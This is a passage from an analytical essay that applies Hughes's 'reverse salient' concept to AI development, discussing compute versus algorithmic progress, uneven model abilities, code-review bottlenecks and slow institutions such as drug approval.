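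Anthropic's experience suggests that this happens in practice. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Epoch AI's 2024 path implied that the largest run in 2026 would take about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Kaplan's statement covers most of the models and not necessarily the biggest. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more.

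Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to find and test better algorithms. Altman said the checks OpenAI runs before a large training run now take as much compute as training a whole model did 18 months earlier.

Some improvements also help larger training runs more. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. A developer without a large cluster would miss most of the benefit. Patel and Han's two factors multiply to a gain of about 44 times in six years for small models, or 1.9 times a year, while Ho and colleagues found six times a year. Scale dependence may be one reason for the difference.

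Algorithmic progress has so far let companies do more with scarce chips and power without reducing their demand for either. Better algorithms would remove the lag for a developer who only wanted to reproduce last year's model, but the leading companies want better models, so they use the savings for experiments, larger runs and more customers. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* treats sudden jumps in efficiency, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, as signs that the industry will keep growing.

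### Repairs to the same system

Most of these corrections are conservative in Hughes's sense. More memory plants and packaging lines let manufacturers make more of the same kind of chip, and flexible demand lets the same grid serve more data centres. On-site generation is conservative for an AI company, which runs the same models in the same sort of building, but it looks more radical to a utility, whose largest new customers may never connect to the grid.

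Reinforcement learning changes more, because it replaces some of the human writing that earlier models depended on. It still relies on the same chips, data centres and companies, so it resembles Edison's third wire more than the switch to alternating current.

The best candidate for a radical invention would be an algorithm that let developers build leading models without giant clusters. BackslashN worries that such an algorithm is close, which would weaken the many proposed international agreements on AI that rely on monitoring large concentrations of chips. Some frontier models have been trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which gives some reason for the worry, but their developers also own enormous clusters and are spending heavily on more. No algorithm has yet freed the leading AI companies from needing more data centres the way alternating current freed power companies from building a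 station in every neighbourhood.

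## Do weak abilities and slow institutions hold AI back in the same way?

A company with all the chips and electricity it wants can still find its models useless for a job, because they do one part of it badly or because the people who have to act on their work don't keep up. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, applied Hughes's term to these obstacles in *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 essay in his newsletter, One Useful Thing.

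Mollick starts from the jagged frontier, a term he and his co-authors introduced in 2023 to describe how AI is very good at some tasks and poor at others that look no harder. Most jobs combine many tasks, so one weak ability can stop a model from doing the whole job. AI companies then concentrate on fixing such weaknesses, as they did with mathematics, and each fix makes many new uses possible at once. Mollick therefore expects progress to come in sudden jumps and advises people to watch the bottlenecks instead of the benchmarks. He describes a reverse salient as the one problem holding a system back, which is narrower than Hughes's picture of a front that can lag in several places.

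### Slide decks and medical reviews

Mollick's main example is Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro, which combines an image model with a language model that can look things up and direct the drawing. He has long tested image generators by asking for an otter using wifi on a plane. He asked Nano Banana Pro for otter scientists explaining that test at a whiteboard, and got a picture with coherent text and no major misspellings.

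Better image generation also improved slide decks. For over a year, language models had been able to condense a book into slides, but they had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were a little dull. Google's NotebookLM instead draws each slide as a single image in whatever style the user wants, including 1980s punk, which was impossible while image quality was low. Until then, the summaries were waiting for a better way to be presented, much as undrilled hubs wait for a drill.

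The example is convincing, but it rests on one user's trials, and users could not yet edit the new slides. Claude and ChatGPT had also become much better at writing slides in code, so image generation was not the only way past the obstacle.

Mollick also discusses Cochrane reviews, which combine the medical studies on a question to determine what the evidence supports. A team using GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 of them in two days, work that would traditionally have taken about 12 work-years. The model screened more than 146,000 citations and was more accurate than human reviewers. It could not open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1 percent of the errors, but a human expert still had to handle them.

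How much the expert's part matters depends on the goal. If the edge cases take two days per review, the 12 reviews need 24 days of human work instead of about 2,700, a saving of 99 percent. The expert's part is then a minor obstacle to producing more reviews, but it is still a reverse salient if the goal is to do without experts, which is the goal Mollick has in mind when he says the process can't be fully automated.

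### Will the weak spots stop mattering?

Mollick attributes an opposing view to the writer Tomas Pueyo, whose image of it went viral on X. In this view, human ability stays roughly fixed while AI ability grows quickly. A model may always be worse at running a vending machine than at mathematics, but that won't matter once it runs the machine better than any person could.

Mollick replies that some abilities may improve too slowly for this to happen soon. Language models do not permanently learn from new tasks, and he cites an attempt to map AI's abilities that found fast progress in reading, mathematics and reasoning but very little in memory.

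In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner gives other reasons to expect AI's abilities to stay uneven. Planning an event is harder to grade than writing code, so reinforcement learning helps less with it. Some jobs also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. A colleague of Toner's who manages a research centre's finances has to know which of the university's guidance documents are out of date and whom to ask for an exception. She also presents the opposing case, that AI able to automate AI research could fix its own remaining weaknesses.

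Pueyo and Toner disagree less than they seem to. Pueyo describes where AI ends up, and Toner accepts that it may eventually surpass people at most or all things. But Toner focuses on the order in which abilities arrive and how long the gaps between them last. Those gaps could matter a great deal to a hospital or a software company even if they all eventually close.

### What the models of 2026 still get wrong

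Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

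Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning time helped far less with pictures than with text, so a developer can't easily make up for poor vision by using more computing power on each answer.

The proportion may be different in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one recent model had already got wrong. Vision also consists of several abilities, though it looks like a single lagging part here. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed attempts at intuitive visual questions by cause. Misreading what was visible caused 53 percent, failing to infer what was hidden or implied caused 41 percent, and faulty logic caused only 5 percent. On tasks that five or more models failed, most of the models failed for the same reason, which suggests an industry-wide lag like the missing alternating-current motor.

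*HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions of seven kinds, also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy. But in *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgement, GPT-6 Astra answered 86 percent of questions about distance thresholds correctly, compared with 71 percent for people. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough. Still, the result gives Pueyo some support, because a model outscored people in part of the area where models are supposed to be weakest.

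OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar unevenness within AI research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded without human help on an estimated 79 percent of jobs monitoring training runs, but on only an estimated 25 percent of jobs writing the code that runs finished models. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, though some of that rise may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate. Researchers also criticized the agents' judgement, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

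Several abilities lag here, but the success rates don't show which one holds research back. The 25 percent figure matters little if engineers can write that code themselves in good time. A survey in the same report is more informative. The median respondent would give up 40 percent of the team's staff, or 30 percent of its computing power, to keep the agents. If people answered consistently, losing 30 percent of computing power would hurt about as much as losing 40 percent of staff, which suggests that computing power is scarcer. The trade was hypothetical, though, and the survey covered only 101 people.

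### More code and longer reviews

A weak ability can slow down people who never use the model, because someone has to check its work. Suppose a job has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 97 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, it completes the job without a mistake about 54 percent of the time (0.97²⁰). An employer who can't tell which results contain mistakes has to review them all.

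*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. AI tools increased the number of saved changes to code by up to 180 percent. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the same developers started or worked on only 50 percent more projects and put out 30 percent more releases. At the 180 percent figure, there were more than twice as many saved changes per release as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3). Some releases may have become bigger or better, but much of the extra code seems to have had little effect on what reached users.

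In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied where such gains are held up. They used records from 718 firms to compare early adopters of AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers wrote 30 percent more lines of code and submitted 23 percent more changes for review. The firms' finished output showed no clear increase, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12 percent. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the code went back for revision.

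Chen and Stratton conclude that code review had become the bottleneck. They also checked whether firms were completing the same number of tasks but making each one larger, which would have hidden a real gain, and found no sign of this. They found smaller effects than Demirer and colleagues did, partly because they measured whole firms, including employees who may not have used the tools.

So the lag moves from writing code to checking it, and faster checking might move it again. MIT Sloan notes that AI tools led to more releases in popular app stores but no matching rise in downloads or user reviews. If developers want people to use more software, they may next run short of users with time to try it.

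### When the delay protects someone

AI companies can work on weak abilities, such as vision or memory, in their own laboratories, but they usually need other people to change a slow institution. Those people may want the delay.

In a 2005 study that Dedehayir summarizes, Takeishi and Lee argued that the institutions managing music copyright were a social reverse salient in the development of mobile music in Japan and Korea. They treat the spread of mobile music as the goal. But copyright bodies exist largely to get musicians and publishers paid, so a songwriter might see the delay as necessary bargaining.

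Drug development depends on slow institutions too. Mollick points out in One Useful Thing that even if AI produced good drug candidates ten times faster, clinical trials would still have to recruit, dose and monitor patients, and the US Food and Drug Administration would still need people to review the applications. He concludes that the rate of approval would become the limit.

He is right about the number of candidates, but AI might also improve their quality. Suppose trials can test 50 drugs a year and 5 of them succeed. Ten times as many candidates of the same quality would still produce 5 successes, because the trials can still test only 50. If each candidate were twice as likely to work, the same number of trials would produce 10 successes without any change in the rules.

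Delays in approving a drug also differ in whether they protect patients. If an application sits in a queue because the agency has too few reviewers, hiring more would help the company without putting patients at risk. But if researchers watch patients for two years because a side effect can take that long to appear, the wait protects people. A drug company in a hurry might call both delays reverse salients, but a patient would have good reason to want only the first one corrected.

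Sometimes danger itself holds an industry back. Dedehayir cites Mulder and Knot's history of PVC plastic, in which the early reverse salients were the difficulty of processing the material and the quality of the products. Later ones were health concerns about factory waste and the fact that vinyl chloride, the chemical used to make PVC, causes cancer. Making production safer may be how an industry in that position keeps growing, so it can't treat safety measures purely as an obstacle.

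AI companies impose some delays on themselves. The Rundown AI reports that at Anthropic, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Waiting for the engineer takes time, but it lets a person stop a bad change. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports a larger example. After a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some reinforcement-learning work while it strengthened security, testing and monitoring. Ending that pause early would have defeated its purpose, though someone who wants the fastest possible progress could call it a bottleneck.

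Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and also called for mandatory safety rules. A company that slows down alone risks losing ground to its competitors, so it has a reason to want rules that bind them too.
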